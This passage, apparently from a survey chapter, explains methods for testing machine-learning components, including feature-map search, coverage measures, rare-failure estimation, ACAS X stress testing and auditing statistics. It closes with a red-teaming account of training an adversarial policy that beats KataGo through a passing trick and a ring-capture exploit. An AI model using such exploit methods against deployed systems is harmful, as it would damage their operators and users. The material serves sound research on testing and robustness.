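7. Go back to step 3 until the time runs out.

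The program converts a digit into smooth curves, moves the points that control them and redraws the image rather than altering pixels directly, so the result still looks like handwriting. For a road, it moves points on the centre line.

Suppose a tester uses a grid of three by three and begins with three 5s: a thin upright one with a score of 0.60, a medium upright one with 0.90 and a bold right-leaning one with 0.75. The algorithm picks the thin digit, and the altered copy happens to lean left. It scores 0.20 and its cell is empty, so it stays. Later the algorithm picks this copy and alters it again. The new digit is still thin and left-leaning but scores −0.10, so it replaces its parent, and the map has its first misread digit. A copy of the medium digit leans left and fills another empty cell with a score of 0.55. A second copy of the medium digit stays upright and scores 0.95, which is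 worse for the search than the 0.90 already there, so the algorithm discards it. The grid is now:

| | Leans left | Upright | Leans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thin** | −0.10 (misread) | 0.60 | empty |
| **Medium** | 0.55 | 0.90 | empty |
| **Bold** | empty | empty | 0.75 |

Picking the cell at random matters because a search that always worked on its lowest-scoring input would probably spend most of its time varying the thin left-leaning digit and leave much of the grid empty.

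### What the 2021 experiments found

The digit classifier was a small network that read 99.8 per cent of the test images correctly. The car's network turned camera images into steering angles. It had learned this from the simulator's autopilot, which drove on 30 random roads at up to 15 miles per hour. Neither network was in service, so the experiments show how well the search finds failures but not whether it would have prevented an accident.

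Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two other generators, DLFuzz and DeepJanus, and gave each the same time, one hour per run for digits and ten hours for driving. DLFuzz makes small changes to pixels and cannot change the shape of a road, so they left it out of the driving test. DeepJanus alters curves and roads as DeepHyperion does, but it searches for pairs of similar inputs where the component handles one correctly and the other wrongly.

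DeepHyperion produced far more failures than the tools it was compared with. It averaged between about 1,160 and 7,290 misread digits per run, depending on which two features formed the grid, compared with 111 for DLFuzz and 43 for DeepJanus. In the driving test, it averaged between 140 and 213 failures, compared with about five for DeepJanus.

These totals contain a great deal of repetition. The final grids had at most 625 cells (25 by 25), so 7,290 failures average more than eleven per cell. Similar failures often have the same cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) took more than 9,000 digits that one classifier had misread and grouped them by appearance and type of mistake. This produced only 85 groups, which the paper used as an estimate of the number of separate faults.

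Counting the cells that contain a failure gives a better idea of variety. DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of digit features. On the driving maps, its average ranged from about 10 cells to 53. DeepJanus averaged about five on the map where DeepHyperion averaged 53. The comparison favours DeepHyperion, since it is the only one of these programs designed to fill cells.

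The maps also gave some idea of what was going wrong. Thin 5s were very likely to fail if they leaned left or had broken strokes. Bold 5s caused failures when part of the figure closed into a loop.

The driving maps were less informative. The map of sharpest bend against number of turns had no region where failure was very likely. Such regions appeared only when at least one axis described the car's behaviour, such as its average position in the lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues took this to suggest that behavioural features may be more useful for explaining failures. But a failure in this test means that the car leaves its lane, so cars that drive near the edge unsurprisingly fail more often. A developer learns more from the finding that failures were likely when such driving was combined with a very sharp bend, because they can add sharp bends to the training data.

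### What a high-failure cell means

For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues divided the number of failing inputs by the number of inputs the search had generated there. They called this ratio the misbehaviour probability. They marked a cell as high-failure if the ratio was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. They calculated the interval with Wilson's formula, whose lower end, for a ratio p among n inputs, is

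[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The second condition excludes cells with too little data. At that confidence level, 17 failures among 20 inputs would not qualify, because the lower end is 0.64. With 34 failures among 40, the ratio is the same but the lower end rises to 0.71, so the cell qualifies.

Many inputs in a DeepHyperion cell are slightly altered copies of one another, which violates the formula's assumption that inputs are independent. Forty near-copies of one misread digit provide much less evidence than forty digits written by different people, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

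The ratio also doesn't measure how likely the classifier is to misread an ordinary thin, left-leaning 5, because the search keeps the lowest-scoring digit in each cell and makes copies of it, and copies of a misread digit tend to be misread too. A classifier with an error rate of 0.2 per cent on the test data can therefore have whole regions above 80 per cent on the map. To estimate the risk in use, a tester would have to collect real digits of this kind, then measure how common they are and how often the classifier misreads them.

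Empty cells are also hard to interpret. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no input with those features can exist or because the search failed to find one. A road without turns cannot have a sharp bend, for example, so one corner of the map of those two features has to be blank. But on the fullest driving map, the search filled only about 112 cells on average. Some of the empty cells may represent possible drives that ten hours of simulation did not reach, and the car might fail on them.

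The maps do not show failures that depend on features outside their axes. Every simulated road was plain asphalt between green grass on a clear day, so no map could show failures caused by fog or worn lane markings. Adding an axis for each missing feature soon becomes impractical, because five features with 25 steps each give almost ten million cells and a single driving simulation takes several minutes.

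Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), describes later work that addresses some of these problems. One program, DeepAtash, concentrates on one part of the map, which is useful when a deployed component starts to receive a kind of input that was rare in its training data. Further training on the failures DeepAtash found improved the components on those inputs without making them worse on others. Another program, DeepTheia, takes its features from a neural network, so experts don't have to choose them. This could reveal a weakness nobody thought to look for, but the map's axes may be harder to understand.

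Zohdinasab collected 48 questionnaires in which software engineers compared feature maps, which used features that people had chosen, with tools that highlight the parts of an input that influenced the network. In 28 per cent of cases, the engineers found none of the explanations useful.

Researchers have also used this kind of search on language models, with prompts as the inputs. The axes can be the subject and style of the user's request. Deciding whether an answer is a failure is harder than checking whether a digit was read correctly, and researchers often use another language model to do it.

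### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures activity inside the network, so testers don't have to choose features. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as a replacement for code coverage, which can reach its maximum with only a handful of inputs. The idea is that neurons that stay inactive in every test may contribute to behaviour that hasn't been tested.

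Neuron coverage distinguished test sets that code coverage could not. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, all 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 58 and 84 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network. DLFuzz and several other test generators then adopted neuron coverage as a goal.

Later results were mostly unfavourable to neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports that more failures were found after coverage had reached 100 per cent. Testers cannot use a measure that reaches its maximum so early to decide when to stop. Coverage depends heavily on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered, which may explain why the figures in *DeepXplore* were so much lower.

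High coverage may not help to find faults either. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, increased coverage and found that the tests detected fewer defects. The inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' answers were more biased towards particular classes. Earlier generators that aimed for coverage did find faults, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests this was probably because they were also searching for adversarial inputs.

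A better formula might fix some of this, and researchers have proposed many. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six formulas, including some that divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a newer measure that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of the data.

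*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises an objection that applies to all these measures. High coverage shows that the tests exercised much of what the network learned, but it may only mean that the test data share the training data's biases. In the bear and dog example, photographs of bears in snow could give good coverage, and the report would not show that bears on grass were missing.

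### Checking that a failure is real

All these generators have the oracle problem. Each starts with an image whose label is known and treats that label as still correct after small changes. A reported failure can therefore be false if the altered image no longer looks like a digit, and so is not a valid test input, or if it has turned into a different digit, which the classifier may have identified correctly.

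In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked how often this happens by running five generators on classifiers for MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet. DeepXplore and DLFuzz altered pixels, and DeepJanus altered curves. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations used generative models, which learn to produce new images that resemble their training data. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks. All except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent such complex pictures, also produced 20 images of pizza for ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image.

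They also tried two automatic checkers. Each uses a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network was trained only on the classifier's training data, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images badly, and the checker rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. Overall, the checkers accepted 84 per cent of the generated images and agreed with the human judges 78 per cent of the time.

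Some of the disagreements were large. People recognised 81 per cent of DeepXplore's altered MNIST digits, but both checkers accepted only 35 per cent, probably because the backgrounds were no longer completely black. The checkers accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, while people considered only 60 per cent valid. The images people rejected had familiar colours and textures but did not form a recognisable object. A tester who relied on the checkers would have discarded many valid digits and kept meaningless pizza images.

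Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. Across the five generators, an average of only 38 per cent of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit. In the clearest example, people accepted 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers as valid, but only 9 per cent of those were still 5s. That confirms only about six of the 100 failures Sinvad reported, excluding images on which the two judges disagreed. By contrast, 99 per cent of DLFuzz's valid handwritten digits kept their label.

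DeepHyperion was not among the five, but DeepJanus represents handwritten digits in the same way, and 93 per cent of its valid MNIST images kept their label. That is encouraging, but DeepHyperion may do worse because it can alter the same digit many times, each time favouring changes that lower the classifier's confidence that the digit is a 5. Zohdinasab and colleagues noted that some of the bold failing digits could pass for a 6 or a 9. If people would also read them that way, those cells do not show a fault in the classifier.

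Better image generators have not solved this. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared two older kinds of generative model with a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. They used the same search with each model and asked 364 people to judge the results. The table shows what happened to the failures reported with the diffusion model when the search made relatively large changes.

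| Task | Reported failures | People agreed image was valid | Still showed the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Across the five tasks, human judges confirmed 162 of 429 reported failures, or 38 per cent. The results for pizza were good, but nearly all the failures reported on house numbers were false. With smaller changes, the search reported only 66 failures on house numbers, but judges confirmed 15 of them, compared with four when the changes were larger. A generator that reports more failures may therefore find fewer real ones, so comparisons of raw counts, including those for DeepHyperion, need the same check by human judges.

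### From simulated roads to physical cars

Driving tests have a clearer oracle, because anyone can see whether a car has left the road. But a failure in a simulator might not happen to a physical car, and passing in the simulator might not mean the car is safe outside it.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three types of driving network separately for each setting, and all could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. They then degraded the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur and artificial fog, at five strengths each.

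The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58 per cent of these 285 comparisons, worse for the physical car in 27 per cent and worse in the simulator in 15 per cent. Failures that the simulator did not reveal matter most for safety. The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed.

To catch these failures, Stocco and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty in the simulator. They ran it repeatedly on the same image with some of its units randomly switched off, and checked how much the steering angle varied. Physical tests of only the more uncertain half would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures.

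Adversarial images had the opposite effect. The researchers calculated a pattern that would push the steering to one side and added it to every camera image. The attack did more harm in the simulator in 16 of 36 comparisons and never did more harm on the physical car, perhaps because real camera images are noisier. A developer who tested only in simulation would have overestimated the danger from this attack and underestimated the danger from blur.

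The study also shows why open-loop results can mislead about a simulator's accuracy. The simulated and physical cars followed different paths, and the physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, even though the steering angles had much the same distribution in both settings. Small errors and delays add up when each steering decision affects the next image.

Differences between the separately trained networks may explain some of the mismatch. All the failures came from altered images on a single track, so the study does not show whether the sharp bends DeepHyperion found would send a physical car off the road.

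Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. In the one scenario they chose, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates halfway. They simulated 1,294 combinations of when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. About 2 per cent were unsafe. They plotted how close the car came to the pedestrian in each simulation, and used this behavioural map, which showed a cluster of unsafe cases, to choose seven cases to repeat on a test track with a dummy.

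The two cases that had been unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of eight runs on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The five cases that had been safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The exception was a near miss in which the distance between the centre of the car and the pedestrian fell to 1.94 metres, compared with a minimum of 5.85 metres in simulation. In another case, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres over five runs, partly because someone had to start the dummy by hand.

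With so few runs, the percentages are very uncertain, but the map was clearly useful for choosing tests. If about 2 per cent of cases are unsafe, seven chosen at random would probably include none. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the team could not have repeated all the simulated cases there. The track logs also helped to explain the failures. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, while in most of the other unsafe runs it kept switching between giving way and trying to pass.

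## Simulated drivers and walking robots: searching for rare catastrophic failures

DeepHyperion's search depended on a score that fell as an image came closer to fooling the classifier. But a simulated robot either falls or stays up. If it falls once in 100,000 attempts, nearly every test has the same result, and a search can't tell which tests came closer to failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for failures this rare in trained controllers, which they call agents. They used earlier, weaker versions of an agent to learn where the final version was likely to fail, and tested there first.

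### Learning from weaker versions

One agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Each attempt, or episode, took place on a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The other agent controlled a humanoid body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The humanoid started from a random standing pose, and the agent failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The researchers made both agents as reliable as they could. For example, they trained the driver on sharper bends than it would meet in the tests, which cut its failure rate roughly twentyfold.

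The search works as follows:

1. During training, record every episode's starting condition (the track or the pose), how far training had got, how much random noise the training method was adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. Discard the earliest episodes, when it failed very often.
2. Train a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and use this network to predict how likely the final agent is to fail on each.
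4. Run the agent on the one with the highest prediction. If it does not fail, draw a new batch and try again.

The third step is cheap because it needs no simulation, and the records in the first are a by-product of training.

Uesato and colleagues trained five agents for each task. The table gives the median case.

| | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
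| Episodes to find a failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided testing | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Guided testing needed 198 times fewer episodes for the driver and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Even including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster for the driver and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

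The humanoid's training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fall at least once, so random testing would take more episodes than training did. Developers often test for much less time than they train. A tester who ran 30,000 random episodes would have about a 76 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

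Random testing is also a poor way to choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. After a total of 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never fallen, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Guided testing quickly eliminated the weak ones and selected a version more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would have been a bad choice, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

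### When guided testing misses failures

A simpler approach is to repeat the starting conditions that made the agent fail during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing, but it found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the poses it fell from in training and still fall from others. The predictor network does better because it also picks out new poses that resemble the old failures.

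The method's main assumption is that the final agent's failures resemble its earlier ones. If they don't, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong places. For example, late in training the driver might learn to take bends faster by cutting close to the wall, and this might fail only on a shape of track that its slower predecessors handled easily. Based on the training records, that shape would then look safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in such a case, though it worked well on both of their tasks.

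More recent work on nearly flawless agents makes a similar assumption. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent's rewards are consistently high and so give a search little guidance. Its proposed method uses the locations of known failures to choose further tests.

The search also varies only the starting condition, within the range that the simulator generates, and neither agent ever left the simulator.

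### Getting an unbiased failure rate from a biased search

Guided testing found a crash about once in five episodes, but the driver does not crash on one track in five. The search chose those tracks because they looked dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability that the tester selects it. Let c(x) be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. After n tests,

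failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose that one track in 100 has a hairpin bend, and that the car crashes on 2 per cent of those tracks and never on any others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably reveal no crash at all. A tester who makes half of the 1,000 tests hairpins should see about ten crashes in 500. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is

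10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002

which is correct. Random testing would need about 50,000 episodes to produce ten crashes.

Now suppose one track in 1,000 has a tight S-bend, and the car crashes on 30 per cent of these. The true rate rises to 0.0005. If the search never selects an S-bend, the estimate stays at about 0.0002 however long the testing goes on. The formula is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

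A very small q(x) meets that condition but does not help much. If the tester selects an S-bend once in 100,000 tests, the weight is 0.001/0.00001 = 100. About 997 out of every 1,000 such test campaigns would include no S-bend crash and produce an estimate of roughly 0.0002. The other three would produce an estimate of about 0.1, which is 200 times too high. The average over all campaigns is right, but a developer runs only one, and its estimate will almost certainly be too low.

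Uesato and colleagues set q(x) proportional to p(x) times the square root of the predicted failure probability, which they proved is the most efficient choice when the predictions are accurate. They therefore tested a track with a 4 per cent prediction twice as often as an equally common one with a 1 per cent prediction. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, they needed 750 episodes for the driver, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. The savings are much smaller than for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires tests in every region where the agent fails.

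They knew the true failure rates from separate runs of 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, so they could check that their predictor had no serious gap. A developer who could run that many episodes would have little need for importance sampling.

One protection, which statisticians call defensive sampling, is to draw some of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when estimating very low error rates in language models, and *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for the walking robot Go2. The robot fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 random episodes, so a tester would need about 280,000 random episodes to see 100 failures. Defensive sampling prevents the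 wildly high estimates, but it cannot guarantee that a short campaign will sample a rare region. With 100 of the 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary tracks, only about one campaign in ten would include an S-bend.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided testing in parallel and using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Running both helps when failures are common enough for random testing to find, but for rarer failures the developer still depends on the predictor.

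Researchers have also applied importance sampling to the outputs of language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and estimates the probability that the model's continuation will be a failure. With more than a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

### Searching for the most likely collision

When events unfold over time, a failure can depend on their sequence as well as on the starting conditions. Two aircraft may begin an encounter safely and then collide because one pilot turns at the wrong moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for such sequences in prototypes of ACAS Xa, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xa belongs to the ACAS X family, which also includes the drone version, ACAS Xu.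 The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xa to replace the existing system, TCAS.

A simulator can nearly always produce a collision if the other pilot behaves strangely enough. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near-collision, which they defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They scored each sequence by multiplying the probabilities of the events at each step. A near-collision that needs two events with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 scores 0.02, so it ranks above one that needs a single event with probability 0.001.

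They used reinforcement learning to find these sequences. At each simulated second, the search program receives the logarithm of the probability of what just happened. If the run ends in a near-collision, it also receives a bonus. If not, it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so the penalty is smaller when the aircraft pass closer together. Unlike a trained game opponent, which needs only to win, the program must also keep events as plausible as possible.

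The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see. The search program controlled the simulation by choosing the seeds for its random number generator. These seeds determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The search program built a tree of seed sequences, returning more often to the branches that had scored well while still trying new ones. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the testers could replay any failure.

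Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters they searched, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time. The search started from encounters that were likely to become dangerous and then looked for unlucky manoeuvres, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. It may also have missed possible near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, so they can't be counted as safe.

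Many of the two-aircraft cases involved bad timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory, and in one case the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. The pilot who had been told to climb then started climbing from below the other aircraft. Other cases happened only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory before obeying it, or climbed or dived suddenly towards the other aircraft. The testers considered these extremely unlikely. The system could intervene earlier to prevent some of them, but pilots would then receive more needless alerts.

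The systems on board coordinate in pairs, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The most important finding was that, in rare cases involving three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and their systems advised the same rate of climb, so the aircraft kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths to a near-collision with ACAS X that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, they found 39. ACAS X failed in some cases because it waits longer before alerting, which reduces needless alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

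The testers reported their results to the developers while ACAS X was still in development, and the results became part of the case for certification. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. However, Lee and colleagues do not attribute any particular design change to their method. The search found the three-aircraft problem, a serious fault, before the system entered service, but the developers already knew about it, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

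Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to failure. It does not measure how often a system fails, because many unlikely paths may together be more probable than the most likely one. Its scores are probability densities, so they can rank failures but do not give the chance of a failure per flight.

### Statistics for tests that adapt to their results

All these searches use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, as human testers do when they follow up a suspicious answer. Ordinary confidence intervals are then unreliable, because they are valid only if the sampling method and the number of tests are fixed in advance. A tester who concentrates on hard cases will overestimate the average failure rate. A 95 per cent interval calculated once, after a fixed number of tests, misses the true value 5 per cent of the time, but a tester who recalculates it after every result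 has many more chances to get an interval that misses and stop there.

Importance sampling corrects for the choice of hard cases only if the tester can calculate q(x), which a person following hunches cannot do. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) therefore test whether the system has any sizeable weak spot, instead of estimating its average performance. A weak spot might be a group that makes up at least 5 per cent of cases and on which accuracy is below 85 per cent.

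Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1. Before each test, the auditor picks a group that might be weak and bets that the system's accuracy there is lower than 85 per cent, say 60 per cent. The result multiplies the auditor's money by the probability of that result at 60 per cent accuracy, divided by its probability at 85 per cent:

- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.40/0.15 ≈ 2.67;
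- a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 ≈ 0.71.

If accuracy in the group is exactly 85 per cent, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 is 1. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. This holds whichever group the auditor picks next, as long as the choice comes before the answer. If the system has no weak spot, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5 per cent, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check the total after every test, stop at any time and report a weak spot on reaching $20, without raising the risk of a false alarm above that limit. Five wrong answers in ten tests are enough, since 2.67⁵ × 0.71⁵ is about 23.6.

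The number of tests needed depends on how well the auditor chooses them. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that was weak on chemistry questions. An auditor who knew this could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who had to find the weakness needed more, and some had reached no conclusion by the limit of 250.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83 per cent and a limit of 400 tests, their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version that detected the problem most often also allowed for the period in which the auditor was still learning which categories were weak.

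Passing a system takes longer. The auditor must set a budget in advance (40 tests in these experiments), and only then starts betting that the groups under test meet the threshold. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget runs out, because an auditor that has found no failures so far may still find one later. A good auditor also needs more tests to pass a sound system, because it keeps finding the hardest cases.

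How much a pass reveals about a system depends on how capable the auditor is. In the experiments, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had a weak spot. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as evidence that the system is robust.

The method makes it legitimate to look at the results early, but a few dozen tests are still too few for a system that must almost never fail. If the threshold is 99.9 per cent, each right answer can multiply the money by at most 1/0.999, so reaching $20 takes at least 2,995 right answers in a row, about the same number as the rule of three gives.

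### Attacking the detector or searching the whole street

Many adversarial tests of driving systems attack only the image-recognition network, looking for small changes to a picture that make it miss a car or a pedestrian. These tests are relatively quick, but they check only an open-loop property, and a missed detection need not cause a crash. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) therefore searched over driving scenarios instead of pixels. Their tool, Sim-ATAV, varies features such as car positions and the colour of a pedestrian's clothes, then simulates the whole system, including the detector, controller and vehicle.

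In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars and then turns back. The researchers varied 16 features, including fog and the colours and models of five vehicles. Even with speeds and positions limited to four values each, there were 31.25 billion combinations. They wanted cases on the boundary between a slight collision and a near miss, because designers can use these to find the system's limits. They began with a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of values appears together at least once, which needed only 47 simulations. Starting from the most promising cases, they then searched for better speeds and positions, using up to 200 simulations in all. On average, this combination came closer to the boundary than random testing.

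One case shows why it helps to test the detector and the car's behaviour together. The detector failed to recognise a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered away and did not hit it. The researchers then ran new simulations with the same colours, vehicle models and weather, varying only the speed and positions. In one of these, the detector again failed to recognise the white vehicle, and the car ran into the back of it. A test of the detector alone would have reported a fault in both cases without showing which was dangerous. A tester who ran only the first simulation and checked only for crashes would have missed the fault.

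Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, dealt with this by checking several requirements at once. One was that the car should not hit anything, and another was that a sensor should detect a visible object within a set time. A third was that no collision should happen shortly after a sensor had failed to detect or locate an object properly. When a test violates this third requirement, engineers can investigate whether the sensor failure caused the crash, though the violation alone does not prove that it did.

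Filtering out crashes that no driver could have avoided also helps. If the search controls the other vehicles, it can drive one into the car under test. In a scenario where another car runs a red light, the researchers therefore searched only for collisions that followed a sensing error, and found one after 58 simulations. The car had wrongly estimated the other vehicle's position, failed to predict the collision and braked too late.

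In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing in front of a parked car, 67 of the 195 tests in the covering array, which tries combinations systematically, violated the no-collision requirement. A guided search of up to 300 more simulations, starting from tests that the car had passed, found only five more violations. The covering array's failure rate is high partly because the researchers chose speeds that would make braking difficult and wrote their own simple control software, so it does not estimate how often a production car would crash.

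## A superhuman Go program that a trained opponent could beat

If a component competes against an opponent, testers can train one solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their opponent won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a setting well above human strength, although the opponent generally plays so badly that a novice can beat it.

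### How the opponent learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, each of which adds one position to it. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

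The researchers trained their opponent in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own side's moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers had to be able to run the network on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but they did not need its internal parameters. During a game, the opponent could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

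An untrained network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the opponent against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo first, and moved it to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough.

The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent took one corner of the board and left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed and the opponent passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for that territory because the stray stones were still there.

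Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The opponent then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also made KataGo give away its own stones in positions where neither player should move, because it could no longer pass. Another trained opponent learned to exploit this fault.

The researchers then trained a new opponent against KataGo with the rule in place. It trained against 11 versions without search in turn, then against the strongest one with increasing search, up to 131,072 visits. This took 2,223 processor-days, about 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training took.

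### A ring of stones

The new opponent did not use the passing trick. It steered the game towards one kind of position:

1. It builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The opponent surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has several chances to save the ring, and a human player would take one. But its estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

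| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing rule. With the rule, the opponent still won 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be from about 58 to 83 per cent. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

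People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the opponent's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page on the team's website, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public Go server, a version of KataGo. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and he beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

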